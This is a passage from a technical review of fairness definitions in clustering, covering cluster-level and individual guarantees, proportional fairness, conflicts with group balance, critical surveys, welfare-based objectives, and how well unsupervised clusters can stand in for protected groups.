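A group can be well served on average and still be badly served in one place. Suppose two distant towns each have one centre, ten red residents and ten blue residents. In town 1, the reds are at 0, five blues are at −10 and five are at 10. In town 2, the reds are at 0 and the blues are at 10. The best centre for town 1 is at 0, where the blues have a squared distance of 100 and the reds have 0. That leaves the centre of town 2:

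| Centre of town 2 | Reds in town 2 | Blues in town 2 | All reds | All blues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Socially fair clustering puts the centre of town 2 at 10, whereas ordinary k-means would put it at 5. The reds in town 2 then have a long journey because the blues in town 1 are scattered, even though moving town 2's centre doesn't help anyone in town 1.

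Simoes, P and MacCarthaigh, in *Towards Fairer Centroids in k-means Clustering*, raise this objection and propose judging each cluster separately. They write g(S, C) for the average squared distance to the centre among members of group S in cluster C, and minimise

(1 − λ)/n · (total k-means cost) + λ/k · Σ_C max_S g(S, C)

where λ sets how much weight fairness gets. In the example, the centre of town 2 returns to 5. Their algorithm, Fair-Centroid, moves people between clusters one at a time whenever this lowers the objective, then adjusts the centres in small steps.

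They ran Fair-Centroid on Adult, with groups defined by sex and then by race, and on credit-card data with groups defined by sex, using 3 to 12 clusters. They measured how much the groups' average distances varied within each cluster, after rescaling the distances so that wide and narrow clusters counted equally. Fair-Centroid reduced this disparity substantially and raised the k-means cost only slightly. As expected, it beat Fair-Lloyd on this measure, which was designed for Fair-Centroid's goal, but Fair-Lloyd sometimes did worse than k-means with no fairness condition. However, Fair-Centroid left the worst-off group overall with a higher cost than k-means did. It was also slow, taking about 80 minutes to find five clusters on Adult. Another weakness is that if a group has only one member in a cluster, that person counts as much as a large group.

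### Guarantees for individuals

Averages can hide badly served people even within one group and one cluster. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, make a promise to each person instead. With n people and k centres, each centre serves n/k people on average, so a person might reasonably expect a centre no farther away than the nearest n/k people, counting themselves. The neighbourhood radius is

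NR(i) = the smallest r such that at least n/k people are within distance r of i

and a set of centres S is α-fair if d(i, S) ≤ α · NR(i) for every person i. The radius is short in a city and long in the countryside, which is deliberate: Jung and colleagues argue that a rural resident cannot expect a hospital within a mile, but a city resident might.

Suppose six people are at −100, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 100, and there are three centres to place among them. k-center, k-median and k-means all keep distances short by putting centres at −100 and 100 and a single centre among the four people in the middle. But n/k is 2, so the people at 0 and at 1 have a radius of zero, and each pair should have a centre at its own location. The two isolated people have radii of about 100, so centres at 0 and 1 satisfy everyone, wherever the third one goes. The definition thus entitles people in dense areas to a nearby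 centre but guarantees little to someone who lives far from everyone else.

Exact fairness is always possible on a line, but not always in the plane. Suppose there are three distant squares with sides of length 1, a person at each corner, and four centres. With 12 people and four centres, n/k is 3, so everyone's radius is 1, the distance to their two nearest neighbours. Some square gets at most one centre, so someone there must travel at least √2, the length of the diagonal, or 2 if people can move only along the sides.

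Jung and colleagues give an algorithm that always achieves a factor of 2. It opens a centre at the remaining person with the smallest radius, removes everyone whose distance from that centre is no more than their radius plus the centre's, and repeats. The circles around the centres never overlap and each holds at least n/k people, so there are at most k centres. Everyone removed has a radius at least as large as the centre's, so the centre is within twice their radius. On address data from two US counties, a refined version was fairer by this measure than the standard algorithms and spread people more evenly across the centres.

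*A Notion of Individual Fairness for Clustering* drops centres altogether. It asks that each person x be at least as close, on average, to the other members of their own cluster C(x) as to the members of any other cluster C′:

1/(|C(x)| − 1) · Σ_(y in C(x)) d(x, y) ≤ 1/|C′| · Σ_(y in C′) d(x, y)

Anyone alone in a cluster counts as satisfied. The motivating example is a shop that sends the same coupons to everyone in a cluster. A customer grouped with dissimilar people gets coupons of little use to them.

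This may be impossible to satisfy, even with two clusters and four customers. Put P at (0, 0), Q at (−10, 0), R at (10, 0) and T at (0, 11). Every split leaves someone closer to the other cluster:

| Clusters | Who is closer to the other cluster | Average distance to own cluster | Average distance to other cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| P / Q, R, T | Q | 17.4 | 10 |
| Q / P, R, T | P | 10.5 | 10 |
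| T / P, Q, R | Q | 15 | 14.9 |
| P, Q / R, T | T | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| P, T / Q, R | Q | 20 | 12.4 |

Swapping Q and R gives the two splits not in the table. Each move changes the averages for everyone else. If Q starts alone, P is slightly closer to Q than to R and T, so P joins Q. T is then closer to P and Q than to R, so it joins them. With T in the cluster, P is closer to R and moves there. T follows P, and the clusters are back where they started.

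Deciding whether a dataset has a clustering that satisfies everyone is NP-hard, even for two clusters. When the data points lie on a line, such a clustering always exists, and ordinary k-means often comes close to one. When k-means was used to group 1,000 German borrowers by the size of their loans, it left 1 person closer to another cluster than to their own with 5 clusters, and 18 people with 50 clusters.

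Later work calls the condition individual preference stability, after *Individual Preference Stability for Clustering* (2022). *Scalable Algorithms for Individual Preference Stable Clustering* (Mosenzon, 2024) describes a person for whom the condition fails as "envious" of the other cluster. *Constant Approximation for Individual Preference Stable Clustering* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that some clustering always meets a relaxed version, in which everyone's average distance to their own cluster is at most a constant multiple of their average distance to any other, however many people there are. This guarantee may be weak, because the paper also shows that, for points in a network, assigning everyone to a cluster at random can meet the relaxed condition if there are not too many clusters.

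### Proportional fairness and the core

Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, give the claim to groups of people, but without saying in advance which groups matter. Any n/k people are entitled to a centre if they can agree on one. A set of centres X is proportionally fair if there is no group S of at least n/k people and no possible centre y such that

d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every i in S

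Suppose a city is building three parks to serve two small, dense neighbourhoods that are close together and one distant, sprawling suburb. Each of the three areas has a third of the population. Minimising total distance can put two parks in the suburb and leave the dense neighbourhoods to share one. Under proportional fairness, either neighbourhood could object by naming a site in its middle. If most residents of one of these neighbourhoods belong to a racial minority, the rule protects that minority even though the city has no data on race.

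Exact proportional fairness can be impossible too. Chen and colleagues' example has two distant sets of three people and three centres, so one set gets only one centre. For that set, the distances to the possible centres are:

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Two people are enough to object, because n/k is 2. If centre 1 opens, persons 1 and 2 can both halve their distance by switching to centre 3. If centre 3 opens instead, persons 1 and 3 would prefer centre 2, and if centre 2 opens, persons 2 and 3 would prefer centre 1. The preferences form a cycle, as in a vote where each option loses to another.

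The usual relaxation allows an objection only if everyone in the group would cut their distance by more than a factor of α. Chen and colleagues' Greedy Capture algorithm guarantees α = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. It grows a circle around every possible centre at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k unassigned people, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns them to it. The circles around open centres keep growing, and the algorithm assigns any unassigned people they reach to those centres.

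To see why this works, suppose a group wants centre y, and let r be the distance from y to its farthest member. The algorithm would have opened y by the time the circles reached radius r, unless it had already assigned someone in the group to an open centre x. That person is within r of x, so if they are at distance s from y, switching to y cuts their distance by a factor of at most r/s. The farthest member is at most 2r + s from x, going by way of y and that person, so switching cuts their distance by a factor of at most 2 + s/r. The smaller of r/s and 2 + s/r is never above 1 + √2.

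Chen and colleagues' example shows that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2. The gap between 2 and 2.41 remained unchanged for seven years, until Cookson, Deltl and Oh used a computer search to find a case where no factor below 2.1508 is possible (*Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, 2026). For straight-line distances, Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2.

Cookson and colleagues describe a clustering that meets the condition with factor α as being in the α-core. The term comes from economics, where the core contains the outcomes that no group could improve on by breaking away. It has several variants:

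- **The Droop core** lets any group of more than n/(k + 1) people object. With one centre, a bare majority is enough. Cookson and colleagues prove that the best possible factor is the same as for the ordinary core, which let them search the simpler one-centre case.
- **The transferable core** compares a group's total distance. If three people are 2, 1 and 1 from their nearest centres and a new centre would be 1, 0 and 1 away, their total falls from 4 to 2. They could object here but not under proportional fairness, because the third person gains nothing.
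- **Cores without centres** apply when people care about who else is in their cluster. Greedy Capture does much worse in some of these settings. According to *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (2024), its factor can grow in proportion to n/k if people care about their average distance to the other members.

*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) offers an alternative to the core, based on rules for electing committees. Proportional fairness also resembles envy-freeness between predictive models, except that people compare their centre with an unopened one.

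Proportional fairness can greatly increase the k-median cost. In the six-person example with people at −100, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 100, it also requires centres at 0 and 1, which raises the lowest possible cost from 2 to 99. Chen and colleagues found that proportional fairness conflicted seriously with the k-means objective on some real datasets and not at all on others. They also give a method that produces a clustering whose k-median cost is at most 8 times that of the best proportionally fair clustering, though it guarantees fairness only up to a larger constant factor.

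### How the individual and proportional definitions are related

The six-person example has the same answer under Jung and colleagues' definition and under proportional fairness, and this is not a coincidence. Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, prove that meeting one definition approximately means meeting the other approximately, as long as a centre can go wherever a person is:

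- If a clustering is proportionally fair with factor α, every person has a centre within (1 + α) times their neighbourhood radius.
- If every person has a centre within β times their neighbourhood radius, the clustering is proportionally fair with factor 2β.

For the first result, take any person j and the n/k people within j's radius r. They could all ask for a centre at j. Since the clustering is proportionally fair with factor α, at least one of them already has a centre at most α times as far away as j is, and so within αr. That centre is at most r + αr from j, by the triangle inequality.

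For the second, suppose a group of n/k people want a centre at c, and let R be the distance from c to the farthest member. Everyone in the group is within 2R of that member, by way of c, so the member's neighbourhood radius is at most 2R. The member therefore already has a centre within 2βR, and switching to c would cut that member's distance by a factor of at most 2β. If centres can be placed only where people are, the factor improves to 1 + β. Kellerhals and Peters show by example that none of these factors can be lowered.

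Applying the theorem to a clustering with Jung and colleagues' factor of 2 guarantees only a factor of 4 for proportional fairness, or 3 if centres can go only where people are, whereas Greedy Capture achieves 2.41. Kellerhals and Peters avoid this weaker guarantee by using a condition from committee elections. Any clustering that meets this condition achieves both of the best known factors, 2 and 2.41, and a fast algorithm can find such a clustering when the list of possible centres is finite.

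### Distance from the cluster boundary

Two groups can be equally close to their centres but differ in how easily their members would change cluster. Suppose the centres are at 2 and 8, so the boundary between the clusters is at 5. If group A is at 1 and group B is at 3, both are 1 away from their centre, but A is 4 from the boundary and B is only 2. It would therefore take a smaller change in the data, such as an error in a recorded income, to move a member of B into the other cluster.

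Karra, Papanikou and colleagues (2026), in *UniFair*, build a definition on this. If a person is at distance d₁ from the nearest centre and d₂ from the next nearest, and the two centres are a distance D apart, the distance to the boundary is

(d₂² − d₁²) / (2D)

They square this, average it over each group, and try to make the lowest group average as high as possible. They call the aim separation fairness, though it concerns people's distance from a boundary rather than the distance between two groups. UniFair combines it with social fairness by minimising

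average k-means cost + λ_soc · (highest group cost) − λ_sep · (lowest group boundary distance)

The k-means cost is there partly to stop the algorithm from simply pushing the centres far apart.

Karra and colleagues tested this on four datasets, defining groups by sex in Adult and a set of student records, and by marital status in bank and credit data. Giving more weight to boundary distance increased that distance for the worst-off group. It also raised the k-means cost slightly and sometimes raised the highest group cost. Optimising social fairness alone sometimes reduced boundary distance slightly. Equal weights gave a reasonable compromise. Fair-Lloyd does not account for boundary distances and, as expected, left them relatively low.

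They also combined UniFair with a neural network to cluster images of handwritten digits, treating the two source collections as the groups. The clusters matched the digits almost as well as those of an earlier method, with a score of 0.66 against 0.69, and the two collections had more similar costs. But these groups are not made up of people, so the result is weak evidence about fairness to people. Being far from a boundary can also be a disadvantage, since a secure place in a cluster that gets bad offers is worse than an insecure one.

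### Group labels and conflicts with balance

Socially fair clustering, its relative and cluster-level versions, and UniFair require data on each person's group. Jung and colleagues' definition, the average-distance definition and proportional fairness do not need these data, so a lender with no record of race or sex could use them.

These definitions give an unrecorded group only limited protection. In the earlier example of 90 people at 0 and 10 at 10, proportional fairness allows two centres to both be at 0, because any group of 50 includes people who already have a centre at their location. Moving the second centre to 10 would help ten people and harm nobody, but those ten people have no claim to a centre until there are 10 centres. A larger protected group may have no claim either if its members are scattered among everyone else and can't agree on a centre.

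All of these definitions can conflict with balance. In the earlier example, with red points at 0 and 1 and blue points at 10 and 11, the unmixed clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11} give both groups a k-means cost of 0.25. Perfectly balanced clusters raise both costs to about 25. Balanced clusters also break Jung and colleagues' promise if distance is measured to each person's assigned centre. Everyone's neighbourhood radius is 1, but a mixed cluster with its centre at one of the points leaves someone at least 9 away, and this distance grows without limit as the groups move apart.

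The average-distance condition also rules out the mixed clusters, but relaxing it by a factor of two is enough to allow them. However far apart the two groups are, nobody's average distance to their own mixed cluster is more than twice their average distance to the other.

Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering*, prove that such conflicts arise for several distance-based definitions. For each one, there are datasets where no clustering meets both the definition and bounds on each group's share of every cluster. Each definition can also conflict with quotas on the centres in the same way.

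Ghadiri and colleagues also found the conflict in real data. On the Adult and credit datasets, a method that guarantees balance left the groups with unequal clustering costs, and Fair-Lloyd produced unbalanced clusters. The conflict should be mildest where members of different groups have similar features, because clusters of similar people will then already contain a mix of groups.

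## What surveys and critical reviews conclude

By 2024, Dickerson and colleagues had counted at least seven definitions of fairness in clustering, and the researchers who proposed them had mostly not considered how they would interact with earlier definitions. Several reviewers have tried to organize the definitions. The more critical reviewers doubt that any of them captures what matters to the people in the clusters.

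### How the reviews sort the field

Chhabra, Masalkovaitė and Mohapatra (2021) describe *An Overview of Fairness in Clustering* as the first survey of the field. They sort definitions of fairness by whether each protects groups or individuals, and by whether it works with any clustering algorithm or only certain kinds. For example, balance can be calculated from any finished set of clusters, while socially fair clustering needs cluster centres.

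| | Any algorithm | Certain algorithms only |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Balance | Socially fair clustering |
| Individuals | Average-distance condition | Neighbourhood radius, proportional fairness |

Surveys also sort methods by whether the fairness step happens before clustering (as with fairlets), during it, or afterwards (as in Bera and colleagues' method, which reassigns people among centres that have already been chosen).

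Reviewers classify proportional fairness differently. Chhabra and colleagues treat it as an individual definition because it needs no protected groups, but one person usually has no claim under it, since only a set of n/k people can object. Deepak P (2020), in *Whither Fair Clustering?*, had read it as "collective desert", meaning that enough similar people together deserve a cluster of their own. Dickerson and colleagues call it distance-based and put it with socially fair clustering, which is a group definition in the table above. Their category is probably the most useful of the three, because it contains the definitions they proved can conflict with balance. The difference between individual and proportional definitions seems small in any case, since Kellerhals and Peters proved that each approximately implies the other.

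Reviewers also disagree about methods. Karra and Pitoura, in *State-of-the-art on Fair Clustering*, list Bera and colleagues' paper twice, once as a method applied before clustering and once as a method applied after it. Only the second fits, because the algorithm begins with an ordinary clustering. They also put some of Abbasi and colleagues' algorithms under balance, although those algorithms limit distances and do not constrain the mix of groups. They wrongly write that a balance target of 0.8 allows a cluster with 80% of its members from one group. The target allows at most 56%, and a cluster with 80% has a balance of 0.25. These errors are a reason to check the original paper before choosing a method from a survey's table.

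The first part of Ali Vakilian's *Fair Clustering: Concepts, Methods, and Algorithms* covers only group definitions of fairness, which concern the mix of groups within clusters, the mix of groups among centres, and the highest clustering cost for any group. Vakilian leaves individual definitions for later parts. Vakilian calls datasets, practical use and criticism of the definitions essential but leaves them out, and the draft's list of recommended studies on these subjects is still blank.

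The draft is most useful on what remains unsolved. When every group's bounds must hold exactly, without the few extra people that Bera and colleagues allow, the best approximation factor known for a reasonably fast k-median algorithm with several groups grows with the logarithm of k. Improving on it would mean solving a long-standing problem about centres with limited capacity. An algorithm with a constant approximation factor does meet the bounds exactly, even when groups overlap, but its running time contains a factor of roughly (kΔ)^(kΔ), where Δ is the largest number of groups any person belongs to. With ten clusters and two groups per person, that factor is 20^20, or about 10^26.

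Newer reviews still classify the literature in different ways. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) sorts it by research goal: defining new problems, trading cost against fairness, or handling larger datasets. In healthcare, Adouani, Annane and Chelly Dagdia (2026), in *Rethinking fairness in unsupervised healthcare AI*, propose five families of approaches, one based on welfare. They found that researchers often adopted a fairness definition without connecting it to any clinical or ethical aim.

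### Who pays for balance

Deepak P made a similar complaint after reviewing more than 15 papers. The main example is a government job with too many applicants for officials to read every form. They would judge each cluster by one typical application, so requiring balance in every cluster is stricter than necessary. Esmaeili and Dickerson later answered this objection with labelled clustering. Deepak P also suggested rerunning the clustering after each decision, with a new fairness target for the people who remain.

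Another objection is that methods built on k-means are likely to move people at the edges of clusters. If most applicants have either no career break or a long one, the few with a medium break may be at an edge, and they could gain or lose from the move. Fairlets work worst for people with nobody similar in the other group. Researchers usually report how far a clustering falls short of its fairness target, but Deepak P found none who reported which people it affected. The argument about edges is plausible, though Deepak P did not test it.

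Deepak P also thinks an even mix is too narrow an aim. Researchers label each attribute as either sensitive or relevant to the task, but some are partly both. A career break after a failed start-up, for instance, is partly a choice and partly bad luck. A public employer might also want to give weight to need, or to what someone achieved with few opportunities.

### The welfare example

Dickerson and colleagues turn the question of who benefits into a formula. They write person j's utility, meaning how well the clustering serves that person, as

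u_j = f_j(distance to j's centre, outcome of j's cluster)

For a given outcome, such as the quality of a school or the pay in a job advertisement, utility falls as the distance grows. The outcome can depend on who else is in the cluster. A group's welfare is its members' average utility. Balance leaves out distance and socially fair clustering leaves out outcomes, so either can lower a group's welfare.

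Their k-median example has two distant regions, each with half of the red people and half of the blue people. There are four centres, two in each region. People value both a short distance and a mixed cluster:

u = (3r − distance to centre) + 3r · (balance of the cluster)

Here r is a fixed distance, and people value an evenly mixed cluster as much as being 3r closer to a centre. If each colour has its own cluster, people are about r from their centre in both regions. Mixing the colours raises the distance to 7r in region 1, but to no more than 2r in region 2.

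| Clustering | Utility in region 1 | Utility in region 2 | Average for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | at most (3r − 7r) + 3r = −r | at most (3r − r) + 3r = 5r | at most 2r |
| Socially fair | at most (3r − r) + 0 = 2r | at most (3r − r) + 0 = 2r | at most 2r |
| Welfare-based | (3r − r) + 0 = 2r | at least (3r − 2r) + 3r = 4r | at least 3r |

The welfare-based clustering maximizes the lower of the two group averages. It mixes people in region 2, where mixing does little harm, and keeps them apart in region 1. Ordinary k-median gives the same clusters as the socially fair version here, so it also does worse.

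The value of 3r for an evenly mixed cluster is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on that exact number. Mixing adds about 6r to everyone's distance in region 1 and at most r in region 2, so mixing only region 2 is the best of the three options whenever a mixed cluster is worth between r and 6r. Balance everywhere can be best if people value mixing at more than 6r, and separate clusters can be best if they value it at less than r.

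One constructed case can refute the idea that a fairness condition always helps the groups it is meant to protect, but it can't show how often the condition does harm, or how much. Dickerson and colleagues reply that their examples are not unusual, because most contain compact, well-separated clusters, and that race and address are closely related in real cities. This seems a fair point for school assignment. Census records may be more like region 2, since near-perfect balance required little sacrifice in Kim and colleagues' experiments on Adult. Dickerson and colleagues also warn that worst-case results about conflicts between definitions may be too pessimistic, and the same caution applies to their examples.

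Another of their examples involves a rule for individuals, under which no one may be more than α times as far from their centre as any similar person. Persons 1 and 2 are neighbours, as are persons 4 and 5, and person 3 lives halfway between the pairs. Centres can go only where people live. If person 1 gets a centre, that person's distance is zero while person 2's is not, so the rule fails however large α is. One of the best k-center solutions that obey the rule has a single centre, at person 3. Both pairs are then far from their centre, whereas ordinary clustering would have given each pair one nearby.

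### Models built on balanced clusters

Dickerson and colleagues also consider what happens when an analyst uses the clusters for another task, such as the shortcut of fitting a simple model to each one. In their example, people belong to two classes, plus and minus, and a straight line separates the classes perfectly within each of three ordinary clusters. Balanced clusters have to be half red and half blue, but most red people need a different dividing line from most blue people, so a single line per cluster makes errors.

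The same thing can happen with a single feature, where a linear classifier is a cutoff. Suppose red borrowers with a value of 1 default and those with a value of 2 repay, while blue borrowers with a value of 11 repay and those with a value of 12 default. A cutoff at 1.5 works for the red borrowers and a cutoff at 11.5 works for the blue ones. But if one cluster contains all four kinds of borrower, the people who repay are in the middle and the people who default are at both ends, so every cutoff misclassifies someone.

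Balance does not always cause errors, even with these borrowers. If there are equal numbers of each kind and two clusters, the balanced clustering with the lowest k-means objective puts 1 with 11 and 2 with 12. A single cutoff then works in each cluster. Whether the shortcut fails depends on which people the balance condition puts in the same cluster, and the only way to find out is to test it on the data.

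Balanced clusters can also mislead analysts who flag people far from their centre as anomalies, perhaps as possible fraud. Dickerson and colleagues describe a set of blue people who live close together and would have their own centre under ordinary clustering. Balanced clustering assigns them to a distant centre, so an analyst may flag all of them. The analyst could avoid this by using ordinary clustering to look for outliers, but would first have to realise that the balanced clusters are unsuitable.

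### Datasets and the choice of k

Chhabra and colleagues collected the datasets used in more than 40 papers. The most common were Adult, Bank, credit-card, diabetes and census data, all from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine-learning repository. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that these datasets are suitable. Some are about two decades old, and few papers explain why anyone would cluster them, which features the researchers dropped, or how they chose the distance measure. Two papers clustered the Bank data in quite different ways, one with k-means and the other with a hierarchical method.

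The reviewers are most concerned about the diabetes data, because illness can differ between races and between sexes in ways that matter for treatment. Clusters that all have the same mix of races and sexes could hide those differences from a doctor.

They would prefer researchers to start from a documented case of unfair treatment and show that fair clustering reduces it. As an example, they praise a 2023 study of race and polling places in Florida and North Carolina, led by Abbasi. Chhabra and colleagues had already asked for something similar, including data from recruiters and university admissions offices, and focus groups with the people affected. Researchers have been slow to change their habits. *Individually Fair Facility Location*, from November 2026, still cites the Adult dataset from 1996.

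Dickerson and colleagues are less convincing when they criticize how researchers choose k, the number of clusters. Researchers often report results for a range of k to illustrate a theoretical guarantee. They object that a dataset has an "intrinsic" number of clusters, so results for other values may mislead. This is hard to reconcile with their own point that clustering has no well-defined ground truth. Sometimes a budget determines k, as when a city can afford three parks. The objection is stronger when an analyst hopes to discover real divisions in the data, as anyone using clusters in place of protected groups would.

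### A welfare-based reply

Dickerson and colleagues offered no algorithm for welfare-based clustering. Three of the four supplied one the following year: Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, give each group h a disutility, which is better when lower:

D_h = [λ · (total distance of h's members to their centres) + (1 − λ) · Σ_i |C_i| · v(h, i)] / n_h

|C_i| is the size of cluster i, n_h is the size of group h, and v(h, i) is how far the group's share of the cluster falls outside an allowed range. For k-means, the distances are squared. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much distance matters compared with the mix of groups in the clusters. The analyst can minimise either the highest disutility of any group or the sum across groups. With λ = 1, minimising the highest disutility is the same as socially fair clustering.

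The algorithm for minimising the highest disutility takes its centres from a socially fair clustering, then uses a linear program and a rounding step to assign people to them. If the socially fair centres are within a factor c of optimal, the final result is within a factor of 2 + c for k-median and 6 + 4c for k-means, apart from an extra term that shrinks as the number of people per cluster grows.

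Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on four datasets from the UCI repository, with λ = 0.5 and 4 to 15 clusters. It achieved a lower maximum disutility than ordinary k-means, socially fair k-means and a method that mixes groups as evenly as a limit on clustering cost allows. Its sum of disutilities was about the same as that of the cost-limited method. They scored every method on the new objective, which the other methods were not designed to minimise, so the results show only that the algorithm works as designed. The study did not test whether the formula matches what people want, because nobody asked the people in the data how much they valued a mixed cluster. The meaning of a given λ also depends on the units used to measure distance.

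The formula and the 2024 examples assume that each person belongs to exactly one group. An analyst could make minority women a separate group, but the formula would then have no term for women or for minorities as a whole.

### Reviews of fairness without group data

Most of the group definitions also require the analyst to know everyone's group. Dickerson and colleagues say that fair-clustering researchers have largely ignored missing group data. They name one exception, a 2020 method by Esmaeili and others that uses each person's probability of belonging to each group. The method needs all of those probabilities, and it meets the bounds only on average. If ten people in a cluster each have a 50% chance of being a woman, the expected number of women is five, but the actual number could be two.

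Researchers who work on prediction have paid more attention to fairness without demographic data. Ashurst and Weller surveyed the methods in 2023, when researchers were already using proxy variables and inferring the missing attribute. In *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (2024), Kenfack and colleagues use separate categories for group data that are noisy or incomplete, that nobody can observe, or that must stay private, because these cases call for different methods. When some people's groups are known, methods can learn from those people and extend the result to the rest. Wang and colleagues focus on which definitions of fairness remain usable when the data are incomplete.

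CDT (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab, distinguishes between inference, proxies and cohort discovery. Inference assigns each person to a group. A proxy is a signal that correlates with the group, which an analyst can use to look for disparities without labelling anyone. Cohort discovery uses pattern detection to find sets of people in the data. Clusters can serve as proxies or as a means of cohort discovery. A lender searching for any set of applicants whom its model treats badly may learn something from clusters unrelated to sex or race, but comparing women with men requires clusters that correspond to sex.

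## Mathematical analysis of when clusters match groups

A lender that uses clusters in place of women and men needs to know how often people's clusters match their groups. Clusters have no labels, so the usual method pairs them with groups in whichever way gives the most agreement. With two groups of equal size, the lowest possible agreement is therefore 50%.

In the simplest case there is one feature and two equally large groups. Each group's values follow a normal distribution with spread (standard deviation) σ, and the groups' centres are a distance Δ apart. By symmetry, k-means with two clusters cuts at the midpoint. It mislabels the people who are more than Δ/2 from their own centre in the direction of the other one, and their share is

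Φ(−Δ/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between cluster and group, which is at most 1 bit for two equal groups.

| Gap between centres | People mislabelled | Balance of each cluster | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| σ | 31% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 2σ | 16% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
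| 3σ | 7% | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 4σ | 2% | 0.02 | 0.84 |

With a gap of σ, the clusters would nearly meet the 0.5 balance requirement used in some fair-clustering experiments, but they are poor substitutes for the protected groups.

For example, *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) reports that US men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The means are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, so dividing people at the midpoint would put about 18% of them with the other sex. Most of the data a lender records probably differs less between women and men than height does.

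No method can get below these error rates using the same feature. Guessing whichever group has more people at each value makes the fewest mistakes. When the groups have equal sizes and spreads, this means guessing the upper group above the midpoint between the means and the lower group below it. So even someone who knew both distributions exactly would mislabel 16% of people when the group means are 2σ apart.

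Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model*, proves a version of this for any number of features, assuming equal noise in every direction. In the worst case, no method's error rate is below a constant multiple of the normal tail probability given above. When the centres are unknown, knowing everyone else's group makes it hardly any easier to assign a new person to the right one.

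More people don't solve the problem. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) shows that if Δ/σ stays constant, the worst-case error rate stays above a constant however large the dataset is. Labelling everyone correctly actually gets harder with more people, because there are more chances for an unusual one. By Ndaoud's threshold, it takes a gap of about 7.4σ for 1,000 people and 8.6σ for 10,000 when there are few features. With 100,000 features and 1,000 people it takes about 13σ, because the direction in which the groups differ is then hard to estimate. (The threshold is exact only in the limit, so these figures are approximate.)

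Adding features can help clusters match groups if each feature's mean differs between the groups. When features are independent within each group, the combined gap is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. With sixteen features that each have a gap of σ/2, using any one alone would mislabel 40% of people, but using all sixteen gives a combined gap of 2σ and mislabels 16%.

### Clusters without groups

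When Δ is zero, k-means still returns two clusters. On a single normal distribution, it splits the data at the mean and puts the centres about 1.6σ apart. This reduces the within-cluster sum of squares by 64% compared with one cluster. A large gap between cluster centres, or a large fall in the sum of squares, is therefore no evidence that the data contain two groups.

Ordinary significance tests can find differences between clusters even when the data contain no real groups. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points from a single normal distribution, used k-means to divide each dataset into three clusters, and tested whether two of the clusters had different means. The standard test found false differences far too often, because k-means forms clusters by separating points that differ. *Post-clustering difference testing*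 (2022) found the same problem with t-tests, although they worked properly when the clusters matched real groups in the data.

Chen and Witten show that clustering half the data and testing on the other half also fails, because the analyst still has to assign the second half to clusters using the same features that the test compares. Their own test avoids the problem by calculating how often a difference this large would arise among datasets on which k-means takes exactly the same steps. A lender could use it to rule out clusters that are pure artefacts, but a pass would show only that the clusters differ in something, not necessarily sex or race.

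### A small minority

Protected groups are often small, and k-means tends to make clusters of similar size. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains this "uniform effect" with a formula. For two clusters of sizes N₁ and N₂ with centres μ₁ and μ₂, minimising the k-means cost is the same as maximising

N₁ · N₂ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

The product N₁N₂ is largest when the clusters are equal, so k-means accepts centres that are closer together in return for more even sizes.

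Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority centred at 0 and 10% to a minority centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The centres are 2σ apart, as in the earlier case with 16% mislabelled. The score below is calculated with the formula, with each cluster's size written as a share of the population.

| Where to cut | Cluster sizes | Score | People mislabelled | Minority share of the upper cluster |
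|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (k-means) | 57% and 43% | 0.84 | 34% | 22% |
| 1 (midpoint) | 77% and 23% | 0.76 | 16% | 37% |
| 2.10 (fewest errors) | 94% and 6% | 0.43 | 7% | 74% |

The k-means boundary moves well into the majority. The "minority" cluster contains 95% of the minority, but 78% of its members belong to the majority, so comparing the two clusters mostly compares majority members with one another. Calling everyone a majority member would mislabel only 10% of people. The cut with the fewest errors instead leaves 54% of the minority in the majority's cluster.

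A wider gap greatly reduces this problem. At 4σ, k-means cuts at 1.67 instead of the midpoint of 2, and 70% of the upper cluster belongs to the minority.

Simulations agree with the calculation. *Spherical Wards clustering and generalized Voronoi diagrams* (2017) varied the shares of two normal groups about 2.8σ apart. A version of k-means tended towards clusters of equal size, while the paper's own method kept the true proportions. *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) simulated 200 records in three groups, with 1,000 features per record, and k-means made steadily fewer errors as the group sizes became more equal.

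Several methods try to correct the bias. Some give more weight to points in small clusters, which also gives outliers more influence. Equilibrium k-means makes the points around one centre repel the other centres, and larger clusters repel more strongly, so the centres don't crowd together inside the majority. It did much better than the usual methods on imbalanced data and about as well on balanced data.

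### A wider feature unrelated to the groups

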